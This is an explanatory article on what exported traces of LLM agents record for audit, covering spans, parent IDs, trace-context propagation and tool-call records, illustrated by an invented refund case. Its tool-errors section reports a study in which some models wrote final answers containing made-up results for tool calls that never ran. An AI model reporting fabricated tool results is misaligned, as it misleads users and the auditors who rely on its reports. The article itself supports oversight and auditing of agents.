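# Agent traces for audit: what exported logs of LLM agents must record, and what they lose

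## Agent traces and the questions an audit asks of them

An agent trace is a step-by-step record of what a large language model (LLM) agent did during one run. The agent combines the model, which only produces text, with an ordinary program that can act on that text, for example by looking up an order, editing a file or paying out money. The trace lists the steps with their times, and sometimes includes the text exchanged between the model and the program. Developers collect traces mostly to find faults and slow steps in their own systems. The same files can also serve as evidence for people who did not build the system, such as an internal auditor, a regulator or a lawyer in a dispute.

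### How an agent works

Engineers call the ordinary program around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. The request is only text, and nothing happens until the harness runs the command. The harness then adds the request and the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool. In Codex, each request and its output carry the same identifier, so a later reader can pair them.

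Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an example session in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The model first requests a test run, which reports three failures. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and writes that they all pass. Anthropic counts four turns, one for each pass through the loop. Bolin would count the whole session as one turn, because he defines a turn as lasting from the user's message to the agent's answer. Anyone who compares logs from the two companies has to know which meaning applies.

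Codex sends the entire history again with every query, so each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the one before. In principle, an auditor who has the full input to a model call has everything the model had to go on at that step, apart from its training. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. Codex's summary also includes an encrypted item that a person reading the log cannot inspect.

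The harness can also intervene between the model's request and the action. Anthropic lets developers install hooks, pieces of their own code that run before a tool call and can change or block it. The call that runs can therefore differ from the one the model wrote.

Many agents also use retrieval. The system searches a store of documents, such as a company's policies, and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt. The model then works from these passages, which may be out of date or irrelevant.

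A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts to do part of the task. In Anthropic's design, a subagent normally begins a new conversation without the parent's earlier steps, and only its final response goes back to the parent. If a subagent opens forty files and misreads one, the parent's conversation contains the subagent's conclusion but not the file reads. An auditor can see those only if someone also recorded the subagent's own steps.

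### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

The vocabulary for such records comes largely from OpenTelemetry, an open standard and accompanying software for producing and exporting data about running programs. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a program, which need not belong to any particular user's request. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace records the path of one request from start to finish.

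A trace consists of spans, each of which is one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, start and end times, its own ID, its trace's ID, and the ID of its parent, the span within which it started. The first span, called the root, has no parent. A span can also carry attributes, which are named values such as the tool's name or the order number. Attributes are one place where a developer can put content, meaning the prompts, documents, arguments and replies themselves rather than names, times and counts.

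Every span also has a status, which a newcomer can easily read too much into. The default value, "Unset", means only that the operation finished without an error, so a span that records a refund to the wrong customer can still have this status.

OpenAI's *Tracing*, the guide to the company's agent platform, describes a recorded turn that lasted 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace contains 24 spans: three for agents (the root agent and two subagents), eleven for model responses and ten for tool calls. The subagents ran at the same time, for 24 and 21 seconds, and each has its own model responses and tool calls nested beneath it. Two of the tool calls fetched documents, and the trace records the second subagent as their parent, so a reader can tell which agent fetched them.

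An exporter is the component that sends spans out of the running agent, usually to a collector. OpenTelemetry's *Components* describes the collector as a proxy that can process and filter data. The collector then forwards the result to a storage system, and the file an auditor receives comes from there.

### Where tracing came from

Tracing in this form developed in large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described a system that Google had by then run for over two years. One web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who saw a slow response might not know which service caused it. Dapper attached IDs to a request, passed them from program to program, and later used them to rebuild a tree of spans. The research systems Pinpoint, Magpie and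 X-Trace had explored similar ideas before it.

Two later projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, each tried to provide a common standard for producing this kind of data. According to OpenTelemetry, neither succeeded alone, and they merged to form OpenTelemetry.

Agent tracing is recent. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, adapted distributed tracing to record an agent's method calls, its exchanges with the model and its interactions with outside systems under shared trace IDs. They argue that such records should be a foundation for security and accountability as well as a debugging aid. The paper describes a design but reports no test of whether anyone could use it to settle a question of responsibility. Commercial platforms have also begun to adopt agent tracing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta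 that exports agent turns, model calls and tool use as standard traces. These traces follow the GenAI conventions, OpenTelemetry's shared names for the attributes of such spans.

### Debugging and audit

Two of Dapper's design choices suited debugging very well but would make its traces unsuitable for most audits. Dapper kept only a sample of requests, and one in thousands proved enough for many common uses. It also recorded the names of calls between programs but not the data inside them, because that data might include information that engineers working on performance should not see. Developers could add their own content to the traces.

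Sampling does little harm to a performance engineer's work, because a slow service is slow for many requests and a small sample contains the pattern. An auditor usually has to explain one particular run. If the sampler dropped that run, the auditor has no trace to examine. If the trace has names and times but no content, the auditor can see that a refund call took 0.6 seconds but not what the agent sent or received.

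The two also differ in their knowledge of the system and their access to it. The person debugging knows the code and, if the trace lacks something, can add a line to record it and wait for the fault to come back. This doesn't always work; Sigelman and colleagues wanted monitoring on at all times because odd behavior is often hard or impossible to reproduce. The auditor arrives weeks or months later, did not build the system, and often cannot rerun it, because the documents may have changed and the old model may be gone. Even with everything in place, a model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. Some actions, such as payments, should not be repeated just for an audit.

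The difference is sharper for agents, because their mistakes often don't affect status or timing. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles expense claims. It reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every span completes successfully, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. In another example from the paper, a scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before securing a new one, and again every call can return success. An auditor who knew that the new appointment must be secured first could catch the scheduling error from the order of the spans alone, but would need the content to catch the expense error.

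Checking the outcome instead of the steps does not help much either. Wang and colleagues ran a benchmark of 96 runs on tasks such as order processing, with deliberate errors in 72 of them. When the agent was allowed to repair its work after failing a final check, the end state was correct in 99% of runs, so an inspector who saw only the end states would have passed nearly all of them. Only half of the runs had avoided unsafe operations along the way, such as changing the wrong order and then correcting it. The errors were planted in small test workflows, so these percentages mean little for agents in ordinary use.

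What an auditor wants to know about a run comes down to five questions:

1. What did the system do, and which part of it acted?
2. With which inputs did each action run?
3. What information did the model have when it chose the action?
4. Which model produced each reply?
5. Which checks came before the action, and what did they find?

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. The inputs to a refund are the order number and the amount. The information behind it is whatever led the model to that amount, such as the customer's message, the order record and the policy. An agent can send valid inputs based on bad information, which needs a different remedy from a garbled amount.

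Nothing on the list concerns what the model was "thinking". An auditor can understand much of why the model acted as it did without knowing that, since a decision that looks bizarre from outside often looks reasonable next to the document the model had just read.

### An invented example: the refund on order 4417

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop asks for a refund on order 4417, and the shop's support agent pays back $480. The shop's current refund policy, version 4, requires a person to approve any refund over $200, but no one approved this one. The agent had retrieved version 3, which was still in the document store and set the limit at $500.

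The trace has nine spans. Indentation marks the parent of each.

```text
support_agent (root agent)          8.4 s
├── model call 1                    1.6 s
├── policy retrieval                0.3 s
├── get_order                       0.2 s
├── model call 2                    2.1 s
├── checker (subagent)              2.0 s
│   └── model call 3                1.9 s
├── issue_refund                    0.6 s
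└── model call 4                    1.5 s
```

In model call 1, the model receives the customer's message and requests the refund policy and the order, which the harness fetches. The prompt for model call 2 contains the order record and version 3 of the policy, and the reply requests a check by the subagent followed by a refund of $480. The harness runs these in that order and would withhold the refund if the checker rejected it. The checker starts with a fresh conversation that contains the proposed refund and the policy passage the support agent passed on. In model call 3, it compares $480 with the $500 cap and approves the refund. The harness then runs `issue_refund`, and in model call 4 the model writes to the customer that the money is on its way.

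All nine spans end without an error. If the exported file contains only the names and durations shown in the tree above, an auditor can answer the first question reasonably well. The run looks careful, because the agent consulted the policy, looked up the order, had the refund checked and then paid. The $480 appears only if the log includes the arguments of `issue_refund`. To find out that the agent relied on version 3, the auditor needs either a retrieval span that identifies the document and its version or the full text of the prompt. Each of the four model calls needs its own model name, since the root agent and the checker may use different models. The check passed, but the auditor can judge its worth only if the log shows that the checker worked from the same outdated passage as the agent.

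Even a trace that recorded all of this would not show that version 3 of the policy was out of date on the day of the refund, because version 4 never entered the run and no span mentions it. The auditor has to check the shop's policy history, using the date and document version from the trace.

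## How spans are linked into a tree across agents and processes

An exported trace is usually a flat list of spans. A program draws the indented tree using three identifiers in each span.

### Trace ID, span ID and parent span ID

Each span contains its own ID, the trace ID shared by the whole run, and, unless it is the root, its parent's span ID. OpenTelemetry's trace IDs are 16 bytes long, written as 32 hexadecimal characters, and its span IDs are half that length. Programs normally pick both at random, so separate machines can create spans for the same trace without coordinating their span IDs.

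OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace implicitly, as a graph of spans linked by parent-child relationships. The export therefore has no master list of steps that an auditor could check the spans against.

The refund run might look like this in an export, with span IDs cut to two characters and times in seconds. The table omits the trace ID, which is the same in every row. The rows are in the order the spans ended, because an exporter normally sends a span only after it ends.

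| Span ID | Parent span ID | Name | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | `a0` | model call 1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| `a2` | `a0` | policy retrieval | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| `a3` | `a0` | get_order | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| `a4` | `a0` | model call 2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| `a6` | `a5` | model call 3 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| `a5` | `a0` | checker | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| `a7` | `a0` | issue_refund | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| `a8` | `a0` | model call 4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
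| `a0` | (none) | support_agent | 0.0 | 8.4 |

### Rebuilding the tree

A few lines of Python are enough to recover the structure:

```python
index = {(s.trace_id, s.span_id): s for s in spans}
children = defaultdict(list)
roots, orphans = [], []

for s in spans:
    parent = (s.trace_id, s.parent_id)
    if not s.parent_id:
        roots.append(s)
    elif parent in index:
        children[parent].append(s)
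    else:
        orphans.append(s)
```

To rebuild the tree from an exported file, a program indexes the spans by ID, looks up each span's parent, and attaches the span to its parent if the parent is in the file. A span without a parent ID is a root, and a span whose parent ID matches nothing in the file is an orphan. To print the tree, the program works downward from each root and orphan, listing siblings by start time. Dash0, a monitoring company, compares this to rebuilding a computer's folders from entries that each refer to the folder above.

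The index combines the trace ID with the span ID because one file often contains many traces. An auditor should also check for repeated IDs, since this index keeps only the last span with a given ID. Corrupted data can contain a loop, in which two spans are each other's ancestors. Neither span appears under any root or orphan, but comparing the number of printed spans with the number of rows in the file can reveal that they are missing.

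A complete trace of one run normally has one root and no orphans. Suppose the checker's span is missing from the refund export. Model call 3 becomes an orphan, because its parent ID is `a5` and no span in the file has that ID. The auditor can tell that the missing step existed and started a model call, but not what the step was or which agent started it. If the `issue_refund` span were missing instead, there would be no orphan, because no other span has it as a parent.

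An orphan can also appear when no spans were lost. Developers can use Anthropic's Agent SDK to run Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from inside their own application. If the application has an active span at that moment, the SDK makes it the parent of the agent's top span. An auditor who receives only the agent's export will see this top span as an orphan and should also ask for the application's log.

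### The refund without parent IDs

If someone deletes the second column of the refund table, the nine spans still share a trace ID, so the auditor knows they belong to one run. But at least two trees now fit the list (both leave out the steps that are not in question):

```text
A. The support agent pays          B. The checker pays

support_agent                      support_agent
├── checker                        └── checker
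│   └── model call 3                   ├── model call 3
└── issue_refund                       └── issue_refund
```

In tree A, the checker approved the refund and the support agent's harness paid it, keeping the two jobs separate as the shop intended. In tree B, the checker did both, which would mean the shop had given it permission to move money when it was meant only to check refunds. The shop would then have to fix the checker's permissions as well as the outdated policy.

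The timestamps favor tree A, since the refund began at 6.2 seconds, just as the checker ended. But this assumes that a step always finishes before the step that started it. The checker could have queued the payment as a background job and returned at once. If the checker ran on another machine, a clock error of a few tenths of a second could also put the refund inside or outside the checker's interval. The parent ID records which step started the refund, so the auditor doesn't have to infer it from the timestamps.

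The parent ID also lets an auditor identify which agent made a tool call when the tool's span lacks the agent's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* put an agent's name and ID, where available, on the span for its invocation. The auditor follows the parent IDs upward from the tool call to the first such span.

### How trace context travels

To record a new span's parent ID, a program needs the ID of the span that was active when the new one started. Within one process, the tracing library tracks the current span and records its ID as the parent ID of each span that starts inside it. Between processes, the sender has to pass along the trace context, which consists mainly of the trace ID and the sender's current span ID.

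#### In a web request

For requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web, the common format comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header called `traceparent`, a 55-character line that goes out with the request:

```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
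| Version | `00` | The version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The trace to which the request belongs |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The sender's current span |
| Flags | `01` | The sender may have recorded this trace |

The third part is called the parent ID, but its value is the sender's own span ID, which becomes a parent ID only when the receiver copies it into a new span. If the receiver then calls another service, it keeps the trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own span. In W3C's example, a request passes through three systems that send the span IDs `b7ad6b7169203331`, `00f067aa0ba902b7` and `b9c7c989f97918e1` in turn, all with the same trace ID. Each system needs to identify only its immediate caller, yet an auditor with all three logs can rebuild the whole path.

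The last part holds eight on-off flags, of which the standard so far defines only one, for sampling. The sampling flag is a recommendation, and the receiver may decide differently. If the receiver records a span but the sender did not, the receiver's span will be an orphan.

#### Into a subprocess

When an agent runs a shell command, it starts a new process on the same machine, and there is no web request whose header could carry the trace context. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes passing the context in environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. The parent process copies its own variables, writes the context into the copy as `TRACEPARENT`, and starts the child with that copy. If the parent starts several children, giving each a separate copy keeps one child from picking up another's context.

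When tracing is on, Claude Code sets `TRACEPARENT` for the shell commands it runs. A program that a command starts can read this variable and attach its spans to the tool execution that launched it, but only if the program has tracing built in, which many ordinary commands lack. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not pass its own OpenTelemetry settings to subprocesses, including the address to which it exports spans. A traced program can therefore have the right parent ID but no address to send its spans to, unless someone sets the address in the command itself.

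#### To an MCP server

Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests to servers that offer tools. MCP messages do not always travel over HTTP, so the trace context goes inside the message. The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), reserves the name `traceparent` for this purpose in a field called `_meta`. If the shop's payment tool ran on an MCP server, the main part of the refund request could look like this:

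```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": "4417", "amount": 480},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) normally requires a prefix on reserved names of this sort, but `traceparent` is an exception. An explanatory document from the MCP project says traces would have broken between programs if some developers had written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and others plain `traceparent`.

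Sending the context is optional, and a server cannot infer it from the connection because, under the specification, servers are to treat every request independently, even when several share a connection. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, explains in *MCP Tracing* that the client and server produce separate traces by default, and that this can be useful when different teams run the two sides. For an auditor, it means there is a second log that someone else holds and that shares no ID with the first.

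### Where subagents appear in the tree

Two products that both record the parent of every span can still place a subagent differently. The recorded turn from OpenAI's tracing guide, with its two subagents, breaks down by agent as follows:

| Agent | Model responses | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | 6 | 6 | 127,957 |
| Subagent A | 2 | 1 | 34,540 |
| Subagent B | 3 | 3 | 89,971 |
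| Whole turn | 11 | 10 | 252,468 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Each agent's token count excludes its subagents' tokens, so the three counts add up to the total for the turn. Durations do not add up this way, because the root agent's time includes that of everything beneath it.

The root agent started its two subagents through two tool calls named `spawn_agent_call`. In the tree, the subagents are siblings of these calls, directly under the root agent, rather than their children. The parent IDs therefore show that the root agent started both subagents, but not which call started which. To find that out, an auditor would have to compare start times or read the recorded calls.

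Anthropic arranges Claude Code's spans differently. Each user prompt starts a root span called `claude_code.interaction`, and the agent's model requests and tool calls are its children. When the agent starts a subagent, it does so through a tool, and the subagent's own spans go under the span for that tool call:

```text
claude_code.interaction
├── claude_code.llm_request            main agent
└── claude_code.tool                   main agent starts a subagent
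    ├── claude_code.llm_request        subagent
    └── claude_code.tool               subagent
```

This arrangement records which request created each subagent. However, a script that counts every tool span beneath the root as the main agent's work will wrongly include the subagent's calls. A script written for one company's traces can therefore assign steps to the wrong agent when it reads the other company's.

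### How the tree breaks

#### Missing or restarted context

When a request arrives without a `traceparent`, a receiver that follows W3C's model creates a new trace ID, which splits one run into two traces. Each trace has its own root and no orphaned spans, so the program that rebuilds the tree reports nothing wrong. A missing context is therefore harder to notice than a missing span with children, which leaves those children orphaned.

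The GenAI conventions recommend the label `CLIENT` for an agent span when the agent usually runs in a different process from its caller, and allow `INTERNAL` when both run in the same process. If a `CLIENT` span has no child spans, the auditor has reason to ask whether the other process kept its own log.

Claude Code sometimes breaks the link deliberately. It does not send `traceparent` to outside model providers. By default, it also stops sending the header when a company routes model requests through its own proxy (an intermediate server), because some proxies reject headers they do not recognize. The same setting controls the `TRACEPARENT` variable for subprocesses, so a company that installs a proxy to record its model traffic may also lose the link to shell commands until it turns propagation back on.

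In interactive sessions, Claude Code also ignores any `TRACEPARENT` already set in its environment, since an automated build system or a container may have left it there for an unrelated job. This is the right choice for an audit, because a false link would produce a tree that looks complete but attributes the agent's actions to the wrong caller. If the link is only missing, someone may still be able to join the two traces later.

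W3C also permits a service to restart the trace for privacy, because a shared trace ID lets an outside service connect several requests from the same transaction. It calls these privacy concerns theoretical rather than practical and asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. If a public service accepts any incoming context, an attacker can also send trace IDs that collide with real ones, so a matching trace ID alone doesn't prove that a span belongs to the run.

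#### Asynchronous code and postponed calls

A tracing library can easily track the current span while a program runs its steps one after another. Asynchronous code queues work for another part of the program to pick up later. By then, a different span may be active, or none, so the span for that work gets the wrong parent or becomes a root.

*strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a fix that wraps each queued item with its trace context, so the context is still there when the program processes the item. Claude Code had a related gap in its events, the log messages it exports alongside spans. Anthropic reports that before version 2.1.212, events that occurred outside an active span had no trace ID or span ID. An auditor with older logs has to place those events by time and session.

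A postponed tool call can end up in a trace that began on an earlier day. In Claude Code, a hook can defer a call before it runs. Claude Code then saves the trace context, and when the user resumes the session, it adds the call's spans to the trace of the earlier turn. If the shop's agent worked this way and a manager approved a refund the next morning, the payment would appear under a parent span that had ended the day before. The trace would correctly show which turn requested the payment, but an auditor who searched only for traces that began on the day of the payment would miss it.

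#### A separate log for each agent

The context can also fail to pass from one agent to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that answers requests from engineers who run computer systems. An orchestrator agent sends parts of each request to specialized agents, which do tasks such as writing a database query or drawing a chart. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating tasks between agents.

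Each traced agent writes its model and tool calls to its own log, so an auditor following a request from start to finish has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context over A2A would allow the logs to be joined directly. Without a shared ID, the auditor would have to match entries by time and text, which gets harder when several users make similar requests at once. The paper lists five of the six agents as having the tracing software, so the joined logs might still leave out the sixth agent's work.

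*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records the handover between agents. In the demonstration, a planning agent writes a short plan and sends it to a coding agent. The tool creates one span when the message leaves and another when it arrives. It can also put the trace context into the message and restore that context on arrival. Both spans can include the message's ID, the names of the two agents and a hash (a short code computed from the message text). If the hashes differ, the coding agent did not receive exactly what the planning agent sent.

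### Who started a step and what shaped it

Even an unbroken tree leaves out much of what an auditor wants to know about causes. In *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a trace with parent-child relationships a "causal account of agent behavior". The account is causal in a narrow sense, since a child step would not have begun without its parent. But they also point out that a tool's result can influence the agent's next decision, and a parent ID does not record that influence.

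The refund run shows how much this leaves out:

| Step | Parent | Earlier steps that shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| model call 2 | support_agent | policy retrieval, get_order |
| checker | support_agent | model call 2 |
| issue_refund | support_agent | model call 2, checker |

All three steps have the same parent, although different information led to each. The outdated policy entered through the retrieval, which is a sibling of model call 2. An auditor who looked only at the ancestors of `issue_refund` would find just the support agent. The order of the spans rules out influence from later steps, but it doesn't show which earlier steps had an influence, because an agent can fetch a document and never use it.

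OpenAI's recorded turn has a similar gap between two agents. Subagent B made a `send_input_call`, a tool call that passes input to another agent. The printed tree shows the call under Subagent B, with a duration of 0 milliseconds, and no line connects it to the recipient. The call may have changed what the recipient did next, but an auditor would have to read the call to identify the recipient.

An experimenter, unlike most auditors, can test a step's influence by changing it and rerunning the task. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed the planning agent's message by one second, which lengthened runs of their small demonstration by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents write software together, the average increase was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6. Some of that increase may be ordinary variation, since the delay did not alter the message and model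 replies vary from run to run.

#### Span links

OpenTelemetry can represent some of these relationships with a second kind of connection, the span link. A span has at most one parent but can have several links, each containing the trace ID and span ID of another span, which may be in a different trace. Packt's *Correlating spans with links* describes a program that combines temperature readings from several sensors. Each reading arrives in its own trace, and no single reading is the parent of the result, so the program starts a new trace and links it to all of them. An agent that writes one report from the findings of three subagents is in a similar position.

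In the refund run, the harness could add two links to `issue_refund`, one to model call 2, which requested the payment, and one to the checker, which approved it. Links can have attributes, and each of these would need a label such as "requested by" or "approved by", because otherwise the auditor would know only that the spans were related. Developers decide which links to record, so a missing link does not show that two steps were independent.

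Claude Code links its record of a model request to the trace on Anthropic's servers. The model service returns a trace identifier in a response header, and Claude Code stores it as a span link. The link identifies the server's trace, but the customer's export contains only the spans that Claude Code recorded. An auditor who wants to see what happened on the server would have to ask Anthropic for that trace.

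## Tool calls: arguments, results and errors

The tree places `issue_refund` under the support agent. An auditor needs the content of the tool span and of the model calls before and after it to learn how much the agent refunded and whether the money moved.

### One call, three records

The call the model wrote, the call the harness ran and the result the model got back can all differ. In the refund run, the three records might look like this:

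| Record | Where it is | Call ID | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested call | Reply in model call 2 | `call_R7` | `issue_refund`, order 4417, amount 480 |
| Executed call | `issue_refund` span | `call_R7` | order 4417, amount 480 |
| Returned result | Prompt of model call 4 | `call_R7` | refund `rf_20931`, succeeded |

*Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's reference list of GenAI attributes, defines where to record each part of a tool call. The requested call goes in `gen_ai.output.messages` on the model span. The tool span has the call's ID in `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, its arguments in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and the tool's output in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. The result as the model received it goes in `gen_ai.input.messages` on the next model span. It may differ from the copy on the tool span, because a harness can shorten or reformat a result before adding it to the prompt.

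The call ID links these records. In the refund run, the tool names would work almost as well, since each tool ran only once. But if a model requests two $20 refunds on the same order in one reply, the harness creates two spans with the same name, parent and arguments. If one refund then fails, the auditor needs the ID to match the failure to its request. A script that compares IDs should ignore stray spaces, because in OpenTelemetry's example the ID in the result begins with a space that the ID in the request lacks.

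Some traces have no record of the executed call. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, application code often runs tools directly, and developers should add spans by hand for any calls that automatic tracing misses. If they don't, the model spans may still contain the request and the result. A missing tool span is therefore weak evidence that the tool never ran.

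### How the executed call comes to differ

Claude Code routinely changes some tool calls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code expands relative file paths into absolute ones for its file tools and lowers Bash timeouts that exceed the permitted maximum. When the model presents a plan for the user's approval, it typically leaves the arguments empty because it has already saved the plan to a file. Claude Code then inserts the text from that file.

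Hooks can make larger changes, because any arguments a hook returns replace all of the model's arguments. A hook that changes the amount of a refund must also return the order number, or the call will go out without one.

Suppose the model had requested a refund of $48 on order 4417, and a faulty currency hook had changed it to $480. An auditor who saw only the executed call would blame the model. An auditor who saw only the requested call would find $48 in the trace and $480 in the bank records, with nothing to explain the difference. OpenTelemetry has one arguments attribute per tool span, defined as the parameters passed to the call. This suggests the executed version, but an auditor should ask the developer which version the system records.

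In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) deliberately swapped arguments in this way. After the model wrote its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. The agent then continued with the result for Manchester. Gurram ran the same tasks with and without the swap, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models. The swap raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The logs kept both the written and the executed arguments, so the wrong city was traceable to the harness. The tools were simulated and the models are now old, but logs of real tools and newer models need both versions too.

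#### Changes after the harness

A shell command can change again after the harness sends it. It may pass through a wrapper, a shell and the operating system before it reaches the target program, and more than one of these may parse the text. For example, `console.log("test")` can lose its quotation marks and arrive as `console.log(test)`.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a shell command changes between the agent's call and its execution. They replayed 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows, using the same path but replacing execution with a probe that only reported the command it received. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained a block of inline text, a double backslash or at least 1,000 characters. It changed no other calls, so the rate for all Bash calls was about 3%. Most of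 the changes merged double backslashes into single ones, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong command ran without any reported error. Claude Code changed no calls on Linux.

An ordinary trace doesn't show these changes because it records the call and its result but not the text that the program received. Yang and colleagues attributed 56 of 102 sampled failed commands to the path, using reference labels based mainly on two human annotators. An LLM judge that read the trace up to the failure attributed 97 of the 102 to the model. An auditor who sees a sensible command followed by a puzzling syntax error should suspect the path before the model.

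Tools that take structured arguments can also alter them. Yang and colleagues found that 10 of 22 MCP servers changed at least one test input. When asked to write a file named `a:b`, one of them, a file-system server on Windows, wrote the text into a hidden stream of the file `a` and reported success.

### Tool errors

A result in the model's next prompt does not prove that the tool ran. When a hook blocks a call in Claude Code, the model receives the hook's error message as if it were the tool's error. If the shop's harness worked the same way and blocked the refund, model call 4 would still contain a result for `call_R7`.

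A tool call request in a trace doesn't prove that the tool ran. Gurram's harness stopped as soon as the model wrote a final answer, so it never ran a tool call that appeared in the same reply. The answer could still include a made-up result for that call. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of traces contained claimed tool results but no executed calls.

For a payment, an auditor has to know what kind of error occurred:

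| Outcome | Did the customer get the money? |
|---|---|
| The harness rejected the call, for example because the order number was missing | No |
| The payment service received the call and refused it | No |
| The call timed out before the payment service replied | Unknown |
| The payment service reported success | Very probably |

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers that logs whether a failed call was executed. A call that fails validation gets `executed=false`, while a call that ran and failed gets `executed=true, ok=false`. Neither label is enough for a timeout, because a payment, for example, may go through after the harness has stopped waiting.

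OpenTelemetry's conventions are less specific. A tool span that ends in an error must have `error.type`, a short category such as `timeout`. The result attribute is only for successful calls, so an auditor has to look for the error text elsewhere, most likely in the next model call's prompt.

Some errors are deliberate. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool for tracing agent handovers that can make a tool call time out or return a malformed response, to test how the system copes. They mark the affected span as an injected fault, and an auditor should look for that mark before treating the error as real.

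#### Failed calls in Claude Code

Claude Code records a tool call in two spans. The outer span, `claude_code.tool`, has the tool's name, and a child span, `claude_code.tool.execution`, covers the execution. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a failure sets an error status only on the child span. The outer span always ends with the status "Unset", so an auditor who searches only the outer spans for errors will miss every failed tool call.

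The output is harder to find. If an administrator has turned on content logging, Claude Code can attach a `tool.output` event (a timestamped entry inside a span) to the outer span. Anthropic states that Claude Code writes this event only when the call returns successfully. Even then, it covers only certain tools:

| Tool | Output event after a successful call |
|---|---|
| Bash | Yes |
| Read | Yes for file text; no for images, PDFs or a second read of an unchanged file |
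| Edit and Write | Only with a second setting, which also logs tool arguments |
| MCP tools | Yes, from version 2.1.283 |
| WebFetch and WebSearch | Yes, from version 2.1.283, unless the call moved to the background |
| Any other tool | No |

The gap matters most when a call fails halfway. For example, a script might issue five refunds and print a line for each. If it crashes on the fourth, the tool call ends in an error, and the trace is missing the printed lines that show three customers were already paid.

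Claude Code exports some evidence of the failure in a separate log event, `tool_result`, which records the call ID, a success flag, an error category, and the sizes of the input and result in bytes. Another setting adds the full error message. Claude Code emits this event only for calls that ran, so a rejected call has none.

Developers can collect the missing output themselves. Anthropic provides separate hooks for tool results and tool failures, so a developer who installs only the first will still miss the failures. Developers can also log the complete requests to the model, since the request after a failed call includes whatever information about the failure the harness passed to the model.

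#### Empty results in OpenAI's traces

In OpenAI's traces, a tool span has a panel called Call for the request and another called Result for the response. Most tools follow this layout, but OpenAI stores the response of an MCP tool, and any error, inside Call. In the recorded turn with two subagents, the root agent called the MCP tool `demo_capability_probe`. The call completed in 87 milliseconds, and its response is in the `output` field of Call, while the Result panel is null. The responses to Subagent B's two document fetches are also in Call.

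An auditor who reads only Result would conclude that the probe returned nothing. If the missing response were a policy document, the auditor might accuse the agent of inventing a policy it had just fetched.

### What the call changed

The arguments of `issue_refund` describe its effect fairly well if the auditor also has the tool's schema, which defines its parameters. An amount of 480 means $480 if the tool counts in dollars, but $4.80 if it counts in cents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace evidence through agents, lists the schema among the required contents of a tool call record.

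Even complete arguments tell an auditor little about what a shell command or piece of code did. The command `python process_refunds.py` contains no order number or amount. Its effect depends on what the script contained at the time, the files it reads, the folder it runs in and the replies from any service it contacts. If the agent wrote the script earlier in the run, its text may be in an earlier tool call. If the script was already on the machine, the auditor needs a copy from that day.

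#### Exit status

Every program returns a number when it ends, called its exit status, and zero conventionally means success. The exit status is easy to log and useful, but it shows only whether the program reported a failure. It can also mislead when commands are chained, because the shell returns the status of the last command. For example, `python process_refunds.py; echo done` returns zero even if the script crashed.

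#### Changed files

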